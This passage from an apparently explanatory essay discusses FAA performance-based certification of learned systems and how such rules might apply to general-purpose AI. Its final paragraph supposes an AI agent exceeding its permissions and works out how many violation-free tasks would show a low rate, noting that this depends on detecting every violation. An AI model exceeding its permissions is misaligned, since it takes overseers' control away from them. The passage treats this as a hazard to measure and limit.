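The FAA prefers performance-based regulations, under which a manufacturer must show that equipment does its job without creating an unacceptable hazard. It expects these regulations to be adequate for learned systems if engineers develop new ways to meet them. A bill in the U.S. Congress would require the agency to consider performance-based standards when it writes certification requirements. At an industry panel, one speaker favoured "building from concrete examples" over trying to regulate every possibility in advance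 (Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*).

Performance-based rules work only if somebody can measure the performance. Nobody can test the most critical aircraft functions for long enough to do that, so a rule that doesn't mention neural networks can still keep them out of those functions until their developers find other evidence. Regulators can therefore favour analysis without choosing a technology, by setting a strict limit on a defined harm and letting developers decide how to show that they meet it.

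This would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, partly because tests can accumulate so quickly. Suppose a regulator allowed an AI agent to exceed its permissions at most once in 10 million tasks. By the arithmetic for failure-free tests, the developer would need 30 million tasks without a violation, which a service handling 100 million tasks a day would complete in about seven hours. The record would be convincing only if the developer could recognise every violation and future tasks resembled past ones. A regulator that wanted more than test results would have to make the developer justify those two assumptions.
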